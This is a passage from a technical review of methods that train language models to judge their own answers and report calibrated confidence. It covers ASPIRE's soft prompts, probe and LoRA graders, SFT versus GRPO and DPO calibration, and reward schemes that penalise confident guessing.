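This is the usual fine-tuning objective, but training adjusts 128,000 numbers instead of 2.7 billion. The team used 50,000 questions from each dataset, set aside a fifth of them to choose the best version of the prompt, and trained on the rest ten times.

The second stage uses beam search to collect answers from the model with its new prompt. At each step, the system extends every partial answer with possible next tokens and keeps the ten most likely results. This produces ten different answers, all fairly likely under the model. For the vitamin question, they might include both "Vitamin K" and "Vitamin C". An answer counts as correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeds 0.9.

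Each question then gets two sets of examples. The correct set $S_c$ contains the reference answer and up to two of the most likely right answers. The wrong set $S_w$ contains up to ten of the most likely wrong ones. If all ten answers are right, an empty answer serves as the wrong example.

The third stage trains the second prompt, $\theta_s$, which comes after the answer. The model's next token should now be "correct" or "wrong":

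$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{\hat{y} \in S_c} \log p(\text{correct} \mid \theta_p, x, \hat{y}, \theta_s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S_w|}\sum_{\hat{y} \in S_w} \log p(\text{wrong} \mid \theta_p, x, \hat{y}, \theta_s)$$

Suppose the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.2 after "Vitamin C". If that is the only wrong answer in the set, it adds 1.61 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.8 cuts this to 0.22. Training changes only $\theta_s$, so the improvement has to come entirely from the second prompt.

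### Why the answers stay the same

When ASPIRE grades an answer, the input consists of the first prompt, the question, the answer and the second prompt, in that order. In models like OPT, the computation at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so the second prompt can't affect how the model wrote the answer. The first prompt and the model's weights do affect the answer, but the third stage changes neither. The adapted model therefore gives the same answers before and after it learns to grade them.

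Methods that change the model itself have to protect its answers in some other way. Many of them use low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trained matrices added to the model's existing weights. Calibration-Tuning, for example, trains LoRA adapters to predict whether an answer is correct. According to *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025), it needs an extra training penalty to help preserve the model's original ability to generate text. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained adapters only to predict the model's accuracy, and the model could no longer answer questions with those adapters in place.

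An operator can avoid this by switching the adapters off while the model answers and on while it grades. But the adapters change how the model processes the question and the answer, so the model would normally have to process both again before grading. ASPIRE can keep the results from the first time in memory and process only the second prompt.

### Combining the grade with the likelihood

To grade an answer, ASPIRE takes the probabilities of "correct" and "wrong" and rescales them to sum to one, as the yes/no scores described earlier do. It then combines the result with the answer's length-normalised likelihood:

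$$g = (1-\alpha)\,\log p_{\text{norm}}(\hat{y} \mid x) + \alpha\,\log P(\text{correct})$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and the team set it to 0.25. Take two answers:

| | Normalised likelihood | P(correct) | Score $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 × (−0.51) + 0.25 × (−1.61) = −0.79 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 × (−0.69) + 0.25 × (−0.11) = −0.55 |

A ranks first by likelihood alone, but B ranks first by the combined score because the second prompt gives A a low P(correct). With $\alpha$ at 0.25, likelihood still matters more than P(correct), because halving the likelihood lowers the score as much as dividing P(correct) by eight.

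The paper's appendix gives an example from TriviaQA. Asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from the song "Gangsta's Paradise", OPT-2.7B answered "Scarface", another film she appeared in, instead of "Dangerous Minds". On another question, the model correctly named Elton John as the most successful British solo artist in the United States. Semantic entropy ranked the wrong answer as more reliable than the right one. ASPIRE ranked them correctly, with scores of −1.05 for "Scarface" and −0.82 for "Elton John". The team chose its examples to illustrate the method's advantages, so the examples don't show how often it helps.

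### Results on the same model

The fairest test of the second prompt keeps the model and its answers fixed and changes only the score. Chen and colleagues did this with three sizes of OPT and three of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Each cell in the table shows the AUROC of the strongest competing score on the adapted model, usually semantic or predictive entropy, followed by the AUROC of ASPIRE's score.

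| Model after the first stage | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Medium | 0.715 → 0.753 | 0.776 → 0.794 | 0.737 → 0.776 |
| GPT2-Large | 0.720 → 0.764 | 0.800 → 0.821 | 0.759 → 0.792 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.752 → 0.783 | 0.822 → 0.832 | 0.753 → 0.784 |
| OPT-350M | 0.702 → 0.724 | 0.769 → 0.785 | 0.740 → 0.772 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.740 → 0.793 | 0.805 → 0.831 | 0.754 → 0.812 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.746 → 0.803 | 0.822 → 0.844 | 0.765 → 0.826 |

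ASPIRE came first in all 18 comparisons, and it also led when the team raised the overlap threshold for a correct answer to 0.8 and 0.9. For OPT-2.7B on CoQA, the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 25% to 20%. The paper gives no error ranges. With roughly 6,000 to 8,000 test questions per dataset, the standard error of an AUROC for OPT-2.7B should be about half a percentage point, so the larger gains are unlikely to be chance. Training the prompts again from a different random start might also change the results, but the paper doesn't measure by how much.

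Google's blog post makes the improvement look much bigger. Chen and Yoon wrote that ASPIRE raised the AUROC on CoQA "from 51.3% to 80.3%". The lower figure matches P(True) on OPT-30B, a larger model without task training. Compared with the best other method on the model ASPIRE used, the improvement is 5.6 percentage points instead of 29.

A separate comparison with self-consistency used AUACC. On adapted OPT-2.7B, ASPIRE scored higher than self-consistency on CoQA (0.926 against 0.906), TriviaQA (0.551 against 0.522) and SQuAD (0.947 against 0.923). It did so even though the usual calculation of AUACC favours scores with few distinct values, such as those from self-consistency. Part of its lead on TriviaQA came from better answers, because its beam search was 29.2% accurate, while taking the most frequent of ten samples was 27.6% accurate.

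### How much of the gain comes from task training

ASPIRE's AUACC looks most impressive beside that of the original model, but most of the difference comes from the first stage, which has nothing to do with self-evaluation. The results for OPT-2.7B separate the two:

| | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, best baseline score | 0.763 | 0.412 | 0.515 |
| After task training, best baseline score | 0.912 | 0.539 | 0.932 |
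| After task training, ASPIRE's score | 0.926 | 0.551 | 0.947 |
| Gain from task training (percentage points) | 14.9 | 12.7 | 41.7 |
| Gain from ASPIRE's score (percentage points) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Task training accounts for about 15 of the 16 points on CoQA, 13 of 14 on TriviaQA and 42 of 43 on SQuAD. It improved the ranking somewhat, but mainly it made more answers correct, more than doubling accuracy on SQuAD. Fine-tuning the model and using an ordinary confidence score would have given most of the benefit.

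This split slightly understates the second prompt's contribution, because AUACC left little room for improvement. With an accuracy of 80.5% on CoQA, a perfect ranking would give an AUACC of only 0.980, by the formula in the previous section. The best baseline reached 0.912, and ASPIRE closed about a fifth of the remaining gap. It closed about a tenth on TriviaQA and nearly three tenths on SQuAD. The second prompt usefully improves ranking but adds little to the performance of the whole system.

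The paper doesn't report results for the second prompt without the first, so the second prompt's effect on a model with no task training could be larger or smaller than these figures.

### What the ablations show

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a method to find out how much it matters. The simplest one here varies $\alpha$, which controls how much the learned grade counts. These are the AUROCs for OPT-2.7B:

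| $\alpha$ | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (likelihood only) | 0.742 | 0.817 | 0.757 |
| 0.25 | 0.803 | 0.844 | 0.826 |
| 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.843 | 0.822 |
| 0.75 | 0.784 | 0.815 | 0.810 |
| 1 (learned grade only) | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.795 |

Each half of the score does worse alone than the two do combined, so each must contain information the other lacks. Weights between 0.25 and 0.5 give similar results. The team chose 0.25 using separate TriviaQA questions and OPT-2.7B, then kept it for every other model and dataset, where it always gave the best AUACC of the five weights tested.

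The table also helps explain why ASPIRE gained least on TriviaQA. The learned grade is about as good there as on CoQA, but likelihood is already much better there, so the grade has less to add.

The learned grade was usually weaker than the OPT-2.7B results suggest. Across all six models and three datasets, the grade had a lower AUROC than plain likelihood in 14 of 18 cases. With GPT2-XL on TriviaQA, for example, the grade alone scored 0.701, compared with 0.799 for likelihood. ASPIRE is therefore poor evidence that a model's own judgement can replace other confidence signals. Its success depends on using that judgement to correct the likelihood.

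Newer work also finds that combining signals helps. *Circe* (2026) presents a training-free method that combines signals from the model's internal computation with the confidence of its output. In tests on five models, the method had the best average AUROC in mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and understanding, improving on the strongest baseline by 3% to 7%.

The learned grade is still far better than the one the same model gives when simply asked whether its answer is correct. When Chen and colleagues asked adapted OPT-2.7B the written correct/wrong question, they got AUROCs of 0.508 on CoQA, 0.560 on TriviaQA and 0.570 on SQuAD. The trained prompt alone reached 0.761, 0.764 and 0.795 on the same answers, with the same two words as the possible grades. This is the paper's clearest evidence that training can improve self-evaluation. Since the model's weights stayed fixed, it must already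 have been able to use the information needed for grading, given the right input.

The choice of training answers also matters. When the team replaced beam search with random sampling, the AUROC on CoQA with OPT-2.7B fell from 0.803 to 0.780 at a temperature of 0.1, 0.799 at 1 and 0.779 at 2. Answers sampled at a low temperature are repetitive, so they provide few different mistakes for training the second prompt, while many of those sampled at a high temperature are ones the model would rarely return in use. With GPT2-XL on CoQA, ASPIRE lost its advantage over semantic entropy, scoring 0.742 at the low temperature and 0.730 at the high one, compared with 0.752 for semantic entropy.

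### How many training questions it needs

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of training questions for OPT-2.7B. The AUROCs were:

| Training questions | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, best baseline score | 0.710 | 0.789 | 0.684 |
| 1,000, ASPIRE | 0.670 | 0.790 | 0.714 |
| 2,000, ASPIRE | 0.737 | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| 5,000, ASPIRE | 0.746 | 0.821 | 0.771 |
| 10,000, ASPIRE | 0.783 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
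| 50,000, ASPIRE | 0.803 | 0.844 | 0.826 |
| 50,000, best baseline score | 0.746 | 0.822 | 0.765 |

With 1,000 questions, ASPIRE ranked CoQA answers worse than semantic entropy did on the original model. This doesn't show in AUACC, which rose from 0.763 to 0.809 because task training had made the model more accurate. One likely cause of the poor ranking is overfitting, where training fits the particular examples too closely. The team used 50,000 training steps for every dataset size, so with a fifth of the 1,000 questions set aside, each of the others would have come up about 500 times.

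The paper concludes that 2,000 examples are enough to beat the baselines on the original model by a large margin. The margin is large for AUACC, but on TriviaQA the AUROC was only 0.3 points higher. On CoQA and TriviaQA, ASPIRE needed between 5,000 and 10,000 questions to overtake the best baseline on a model that had task training on 50,000. The paper doesn't report how those baselines would perform after task training on smaller sets, so it's unclear how many questions are needed before the second prompt starts to help.

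Later methods have needed less data. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) reports that training on as few as 1,000 of a model's graded answers can far outperform methods that involve no training. It trained LoRA adapters and tested them on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) uses only 160 different training examples, but its method uses reinforcement learning and predicts an outside judge's scores. These results suggest that learning self-evaluation doesn't always require tens of thousands of questions. They don't show which change reduced the need for data, because the models, tasks and training methods all differ from ASPIRE's.

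### What it costs to run and to train

At test time, ASPIRE needs one extra forward pass, while semantic entropy needs ten more answers. The extra pass takes fairly little compute because the model keeps its computations for the question and answer in memory and has to process only the 50 vectors of the second prompt. Perplexity takes about as much compute as ASPIRE, but its AUROC on OPT-2.7B was 2.7 to 6.9 percentage points lower.

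Training takes more computation than the paper's analysis suggests. Chen and colleagues describe its complexity as the same as that of standard soft prompt tuning, which is true of how computation grows with the amount of data, but the total is several times greater. The third stage has as many steps as the first, and each step handles three answers per question instead of one. If the inputs are of similar length, the two stages together need roughly four times the computation of the first. Generating ten answers to each of 50,000 questions adds more. A company that answers millions of questions would soon make up for this through more efficient scoring, but for a small project, sampling ten answers from the fine-tuned model may take less computation overall.

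The operator also needs access to the model's internals, because a soft prompt consists of vectors that can't be entered as text. ASPIRE therefore works with open models or a company's own, but not with commercial models that accept only text.

### Limits and later tests

No published work appears to replicate ASPIRE on current models or compare it directly with a newer method. Later studies changed several parts of the method at once, so they test the general idea of training a model on its own graded answers more than ASPIRE's particular design.

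It is still unclear whether ASPIRE works as well on larger models. Chen and colleagues trained models of up to 2.7 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power for larger ones. They expected similar improvements at any size, but their results give only mixed support for this. Among the OPT models, the AUROC gain on CoQA grew from 2.2 percentage points at 350 million parameters to 5.6 at 2.7 billion. Among the GPT-2 models, it was 3.8 points for the smallest and 3.2 for the largest. In *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026), soft prompts worked on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, but they were meant to reduce false statements, so they don't settle whether a second prompt can grade answers at that size.

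The paper also leaves a gap on calibration. It reports neither an ECE nor a Brier score, though the blog post describes the selection score as indicating the probability that an answer is correct. The combined score is hard to read as a probability. In one appendix example, the model correctly answered that the actress Anne Bancroft was born in the 1930s, and ASPIRE's score was −0.90, which is 0.41 when converted back from a logarithm.

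The training loss is a further reason not to read ASPIRE's uncorrected score as a percentage. It averages over the right answers and the wrong answers separately, so the two groups count equally, however often the model is right. If some kind of answer makes up the same share of both groups, training pushes its P(correct) towards 0.5. But if 80% of the answers that the model returns are right, and they otherwise resemble the training examples, an answer of this kind has an 80% chance of being correct. This doesn't harm the ranking much, and an operator could correct the percentages with a set of labelled questions.

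Later studies do measure calibration. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* found that fine-tuning significantly improved ECE and AUROC. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) is closer to ASPIRE's design, because it keeps the model frozen and trains a small separate network to predict whether an answer is correct. It reports AUROC and the Brier skill score, which compares a Brier score with that of a simple reference forecast, such as always predicting the average accuracy.

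Another limit is that all three datasets have short reference answers, often a name, a date or a phrase from a passage. A single grade makes sense for "Vitamin C", but a page of medical advice may contain nine correct statements and one dangerous mistake. Word overlap with a reference would also be a poor way to label such a page. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* trains a model to predict several quality scores that a judge would give an open-ended answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) still checks answers against a reference, but uses a second language model to do so. The model being tested reasons before it answers, then writes its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

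## Supervised training of self-evaluation in current models

ASPIRE trained 50 vectors so that a frozen model would follow its answer with "correct" or "wrong", using labels based on word overlap. Later methods vary the trained parameters, the target output, and the source of the labels.

Training a probe, a small classifier on the model's activations, takes the least compute. A probe leaves the language model unchanged but can use only the information that the activations already contain in a readable form. LoRA adapters change the activations, and full fine-tuning can change every weight, at the risk of changing the answers too. A soft prompt falls between a probe and these methods because its vectors start a new computation over the question and answer, which may bring out information that a probe would miss.

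Models are usually trained to answer with a single token such as "Yes", whose probability becomes the score. A written percentage also works on systems that return only text. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) instead uses a scale of 16 expressions, from "certain" to "impossible". *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) had earlier tried such phrases with limited success on GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. After training to hedge, GPT-3 was right 74% of the time when it hedged and 83% when it didn't. After training to express certainty, it was right 79% of the time whether or not it did so.

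*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. Users can easily understand this reply, but training fixes the threshold for giving it, so an operator can't easily make the system more or less cautious later.

### Two early designs

Training models to write their confidence as a percentage goes back to Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 of its own answers to addition and subtraction problems, 100 for each kind of problem. Each answer's label was GPT-3's accuracy on that kind of problem. For example, GPT-3 correctly rounded 57,368 to 57,400, but the label was 19% because it usually failed at such problems. A model can learn from these labels which kinds of problem are hard for it, but not whether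 a particular answer is right.

For comparison, the team also trained GPT-3 to predict "True" or "False" for each answer, with the actual result as the label. They tested both versions on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Score | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
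|---|---|---|
| Written percentage, trained | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of "True", trained | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Probability of the answer itself, untrained | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| The same percentage every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on the questions with several right answers, compared with 21% on the training problems. The written percentage adapted best to this increase, though it was still too low. On multiplication and division, the written percentage did no better than a constant estimate. Lin and colleagues describe the written percentages as generalising well to both tests, but the table supports this only for the questions with several right answers.

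In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues moved from arithmetic to general questions and labelled each answer separately. They collected about 20,000 answers to questions from 16 datasets, and a second language model graded the answers. They then trained three kinds of grader for six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, with 7 or 13 billion parameters:

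- a probe on the last layer of the frozen model
- the same probe with LoRA adapters added to the model
- LoRA adapters alone, with a written question about whether the answer was correct and two tokens for "no" and "yes"

The probe beat untrained methods on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When the models wrote their own answers to MMLU questions, good results required adapters and a written question. Adapters trained only on multiple choice outperformed a probe trained on written answers when both graded written answers. ASPIRE's success with frozen weights is consistent with this, because its second prompt could change the activations from which the model produced its grade.

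Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions cut the average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 and raised the AUROC from 0.702 to 0.716. Kapoor and colleagues also varied the number of graded answers from 200 to 20,000. Most of the benefit came from the first 1,000, and answers beyond about 5,000 added little.

### One current model, trained in three ways

Xie and colleagues trained a single set of weights both to answer and to grade, so the model doesn't have to switch adapters. They started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and used 35,000 training examples, 5,000 for each of seven tasks. In four tasks, the model chooses from fixed labels, and its confidence is the probability of the chosen label, rescaled over the permitted labels. In the other three, GSM8K and the two forms of TriviaQA, its confidence comes from the yes/no question about its own answer.

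The team trained three versions of the model for 1,600 steps each:

- Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a target text. After a wrong answer, the target for the yes/no question is "No".
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A correct response earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and the same applied to the yes/no judgement.
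- DPO, a form of preference training, uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the model.

The three versions used the same prompts, but their training signals were not equally informative. For GSM8K and TriviaQA answers, the rejected response in each DPO pair was an empty string. Such pairs train the model to prefer a right answer to no answer, but teach it little about how right answers differ from wrong ones.

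The supervised version also needed solutions to imitate. GSM8K comes with worked solutions, but fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on them cut its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%. The reasoning in those solutions is quite different from Qwen3-4B's own, so the model had to learn an unfamiliar way of working while also learning to assess itself. Xie and colleagues therefore used self-distillation. They sampled several solutions from the model and kept the first one that reached the right final answer. Training on these raised accuracy to 94.6%. To teach self-evaluation, they mixed the model's correct and incorrect solutions and labelled them accordingly.

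These are the results, with averages for the two groups of tasks calculated from the paper's figures:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, all seven tasks | AUROC, yes/no question (three tasks) | AUROC, fixed labels (four tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.910 | 0.857 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.851 | 0.778 |
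| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.777 | 0.791 |

Supervised fine-tuning was clearly the best of the three for confidence. It improved AUROC and ECE on every task, although accuracy on TriviaQA without a text fell from 54.2% to 52.5%. All the tests used the same seven tasks as the training data, so the conditions were favourable.

The objectives explain much of the difference in calibration. Suppose a certain kind of answer is right with probability $p$, and the model says "Yes" to it with probability $q$. The supervised loss is log loss, a proper scoring rule, so if 70% of these answers are right, the model does best by giving "Yes" a probability of 0.7. The average GRPO reward is

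$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

For $p=0.7$ this equals $0.3+0.4q$, so the reward keeps rising until $q$ reaches 1. If $p$ is below 0.5, the best value of $q$ is 0. GRPO also penalises drifting from the starting model, but the penalty's weight of 0.001 was probably too small to make much difference.

DPO has a similar problem. If the starting model says "Yes" with probability $q_0$, the loss is lowest when

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

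Xie and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, which makes the exponent 20. If the model starts undecided and 70% of the answers are right, the ideal odds for "Yes" are about 23 million to one. Training for 1,600 steps may not reach those odds, but it moves the model toward them.

The results on TriviaQA without a text fit this well. The table sorts each version's answers by confidence, splits them into ten equal groups and gives the average confidence followed by the actual accuracy:

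| Group (1 = least confident) | Starting model | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% / 17% | 12% / 5% | 0% / 14% |
| 3 | 23% / 24% | 23% / 15% | 0% / 17% |
| 4 | 98% / 34% | 31% / 23% | 0% / 30% |
| 5 | 100% / 45% | 46% / 44% | 1% / 44% |
| 6 | 100% / 59% | 64% / 64% | 96% / 67% |
| 8 | 100% / 82% | 86% / 91% | 100% / 89% |
| 10 | 100% / 94% | 94% / 98% | 100% / 96% |

After GRPO, confidence jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 at about 50% accuracy, where the reward changes direction. The starting model made the same jump too early, when only a third of its answers were right. GRPO therefore improved the yes/no decision without producing useful percentages. The supervised version's confidence rises gradually with accuracy, which also makes it easier to choose a threshold for decisions such as when to look up extra information.

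### Does reinforcement learning damage confidence?

Compared with the starting model, GRPO left the average AUROC almost unchanged and lowered the ECE, so the claim in the paper's abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability" is mostly wrong. On the yes/no question, the focus of self-evaluation, GRPO raised the AUROC from 0.822 to 0.851. The AUROC fell on the fixed-label tasks, mainly because of the news-classification set AG News, where it dropped from 0.750 to 0.700.

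DPO lowered the average AUROC, but GSM8K accounts for nearly all of the drop. AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.773 to 0.629, while the average over the other six tasks was 0.812 before training and 0.811 after. The empty rejected answers may have contributed to the GSM8K drop, but they can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA had them too and its AUROC rose.

The lower ECEs partly reflect higher accuracy, because an overconfident model's ECE falls as its accuracy rises, even if its confidence stays the same. Xie and colleagues make this point about GRPO, with which accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points and ECE fell by 2.8. With DPO, accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6.

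The experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the original overconfidence, because Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through that stage. Testing this would require measuring the same model before and after it. The results show that supervised training can correct a model's poor calibration, and that further GRPO with these rewards or DPO with these preference pairs is much less effective.

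Independent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback damages calibration, but this evidence is fairly old. Xie and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues as showing that such training causes systematic overconfidence. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found the same kind of problem in one model, but adjusting the temperature largely fixed it, which suggests that the training had distorted the model's probabilities without destroying the information in them.

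The outcome also seems to vary between models. GLM-4's ECE on the four fixed-label tasks averaged 0.041 without extra training, compared with 0.165 for Qwen3-4B. If GLM-4 went through reinforcement learning, as nearly all current models do, it remained well calibrated on these tasks.

Reinforcement learning can also improve self-evaluation if the model is rewarded for it. In an experiment in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, the reward depended partly on how accurately Qwen3-4B-Base predicted a judge's scores for its own answers. Reinforcement learning alone improved the predictions on all four test sets. The harm in the GRPO comparison therefore seems to come from a reward that gives no credit for intermediate confidence.

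### Does training create the ability or bring it out?

A model seems to have much of the information it needs for self-evaluation before anyone trains it to grade answers. Training makes that information easier to use and, given suitable labels, turns it into realistic percentages. Training on a thousand graded answers improved a model's grading considerably, though so few examples could hardly have taught it the facts behind MMLU's 57 subjects.

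Lin and colleagues found early evidence of this when they put 50 labelled examples in GPT-3's prompt instead of fine-tuning it, and its calibration came close to that of the fine-tuned model. They argued that 50 examples cover too few kinds of problem for GPT-3 to learn what makes each kind hard, so it must have been using features it already had.

Some of those features may be quite superficial. The team also trained a simple statistical model that was given only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On questions with several right answers, its Brier score was 0.297, against 0.290 for fine-tuned GPT-3. On multiplication and division, GPT-3 had a clearer lead, with 0.127 against 0.177. GPT-3 had learned more than these simple cues, but the small gap on questions with several right answers is only weak evidence of that.

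Kapoor and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the answers in their training data with wrong ones while keeping the original labels. A grader trained on this data could learn which questions tended to cause errors, but not what made an answer correct. It did about as well as a probe and significantly worse than a grader trained on the real answers. Recognising hard questions thus accounts for a good part of self-evaluation, but checking the answer also contributes.

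The same study found that a model doesn't need access to its own internal state for self-evaluation. Mistral 7B, trained to grade Llama 2 7B's answers, achieved a better AUROC than Llama trained to grade its own. Classifiers that used general-purpose text embeddings were also competitive with probes on the models' activations. So the trained ability is mostly ordinary knowledge about questions and answers, which fits Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) experiment, where model-specific differences were small. An open model can therefore grade the answers of a commercial one whose internals are hidden.

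### Predicting a judge's scores

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* makes the strongest claim that the ability exists before training. Zhang, Shan and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B-Base to predict how GPT-5.4 would score its open-ended answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, on a scale from 0 to 9. The model had a few examples in its prompt but no special training. The team measured agreement as

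$$\left(1-\frac{\text{MAE}}{9}\right)^2$$

where MAE is the average difference between the predicted and actual scores. They call this calibration, although it measures agreement with a judge. The base model reached 0.63 on HelpSteer2, a set of rated responses, and between 0.50 and 0.70 on three other benchmarks.

The paper describes these results as well above random guessing, but that comparison exaggerates the base model's ability to evaluate its own answers. If the judge gives a 5, a digit picked at random will be off by 2.5 points on average, which gives an agreement slightly above 0.5. The base model scored 0.504 on WildBench and 0.517 on Arena-Hard, where the judge's average for helpfulness, correctness and coherence was about 5. A model that always predicted a typical score could do much better than random without examining its answer, and the base model was better at predicting middling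 scores than very high or very low ones. It probably had some real ability, especially on AlpacaEval, where it reached 0.702 on answers that the judge scored much higher.

The training method, called SEE, alternates between two phases:

1. In the reinforcement learning phase, the model writes an answer and predicts its five scores. The reward gives 70% of the weight to the judge's view of the answer's quality and 30% to the accuracy of the predictions.
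2. In the supervised phase, the judge's scores replace the model's predictions, and the model trains on those score tokens alone. The examples cover high, middling and low scores as evenly as possible, so that always predicting a middling score doesn't pay.

After 15 rounds of SEE, agreement on HelpSteer2 had risen from 0.632 to 0.731, while reinforcement learning alone reached 0.675 with about 5,000 examples. In SEE, the model wrote new answers to all 160 prompts in every round, so the judge must have scored at least 2,400 answers, which means the method reduces the number of prompts needed more than the amount of grading.

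SEE also beat reinforcement learning alone when the team trained Llama-3-8B, and when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored the answers instead of GPT-5.4. The predictions therefore reflect more than one judge's scoring. However, the team trained each version only once, and every judge was a language model. If the judges all make the same mistake, a model can predict their scores perfectly and still misjudge its answers.

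### Reading internal signals without training

The training-free method in *Circe* looks for signs of a correct answer inside the model's layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, followed by a feed-forward step, which processes the result. Circe combines three measurements:

- It runs each feed-forward step with and without that layer's attention update, and compares the difference with the attention updates of up to four layers before. Correct answers tend to show closer agreement in direction.
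- It tracks how far the model's internal representation moves from layer to layer and how sharply it changes direction.
- It computes the likelihood of the answer.

Across five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the score's average AUROC ranged from 0.659 on knowledge questions to 0.774 on mathematics. Over all six benchmarks, the average was 0.718, compared with 0.689 for the two internal measurements together and 0.595 for likelihood alone. With Llama-3-8B, computing the score took 0.67 seconds per GSM8K answer, in addition to the 3.69 seconds taken to generate the answer.

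Circe needs labels, even though it trains no parameters. Miao, Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of each benchmark's questions, tried 5,151 combinations of weights for the three measurements, and chose a different combination for each subject area. The feed-forward comparison received 76% of the weight on knowledge questions and 7% on reasoning questions. A user with a new kind of task would have to find suitable weights again or hope that an existing set works.

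The study also tested P(True), and the results look very different from those of Xie and colleagues. P(True) had an average AUROC between 0.45 and 0.49 in every subject area, while the yes/no question had given at least 0.69 on newer models. Qwen2.5-14B's AUROC on mathematics was only 0.30, which means its wrong answers usually got higher P(True) scores than its right ones. A consistently backwards score would be informative if reversed, so the cause may be the prompt or how the model responded to it, rather than a lack of knowledge.

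Llama-3-8B's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.442 on GSM8K and the harder TheoremQA when they were tested separately, and 0.793 when they were mixed. The most likely reason for the rise is that P(True) was higher on the easier questions, which is enough for a good AUROC on a mixture even if P(True) doesn't separate right from wrong answers to similar questions.

Circe also outperformed two trained classifiers that use Llama-3-8B's internal states, scoring between 0.629 and 0.798 on four benchmarks, while the classifiers scored between 0.458 and 0.575. But one classifier was trained on prepared answers to other questions or on a fixed answer set, and the other on Wikipedia, so neither was trained on Llama's own graded answers to these benchmarks. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how badly a classifier can do away from its training data than of whether training is worthwhile.

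## Reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through a problem before answering. In the standard version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check assigns a reward of 1 to a correct final answer and 0 to anything else, as in Xie and colleagues' GRPO training. This works well for accuracy, but a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer the model was sure of.

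### Why guessing costs nothing

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly. Under RLVR, its average reward is $p$ if it answers and 0 if it writes "I don't know", so answering is the better choice whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a random guess on a question with four options has an average reward of 0.25. A wrong answer stated with complete certainty gets a reward of 0, the same as "I don't know".

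In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this incentive helps explain why even the best models still make up facts. They compare the models to students who guess on a hard exam, and blame how developers test models as well as how they train them. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*.

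Their remedy is to penalize errors, using the same scoring rule as the Behavioral Alignment Score. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$, so answering has a positive expected score only if the probability $p$ of being right is greater than the threshold $t$. With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance scores $-0.2$.

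With a single threshold, though, the model only has to learn whether an answer's chance of being right is above or below it. Answers with a 76% and a 99% chance of being right are both above a threshold of 0.75, so the model gets no extra reward for telling them apart.

### Rewarding the stated percentage

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after its answer, and subtract the squared error of that number from the usual reward. With $z=1$ for a correct answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

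$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. The team calls the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR.

A correct answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

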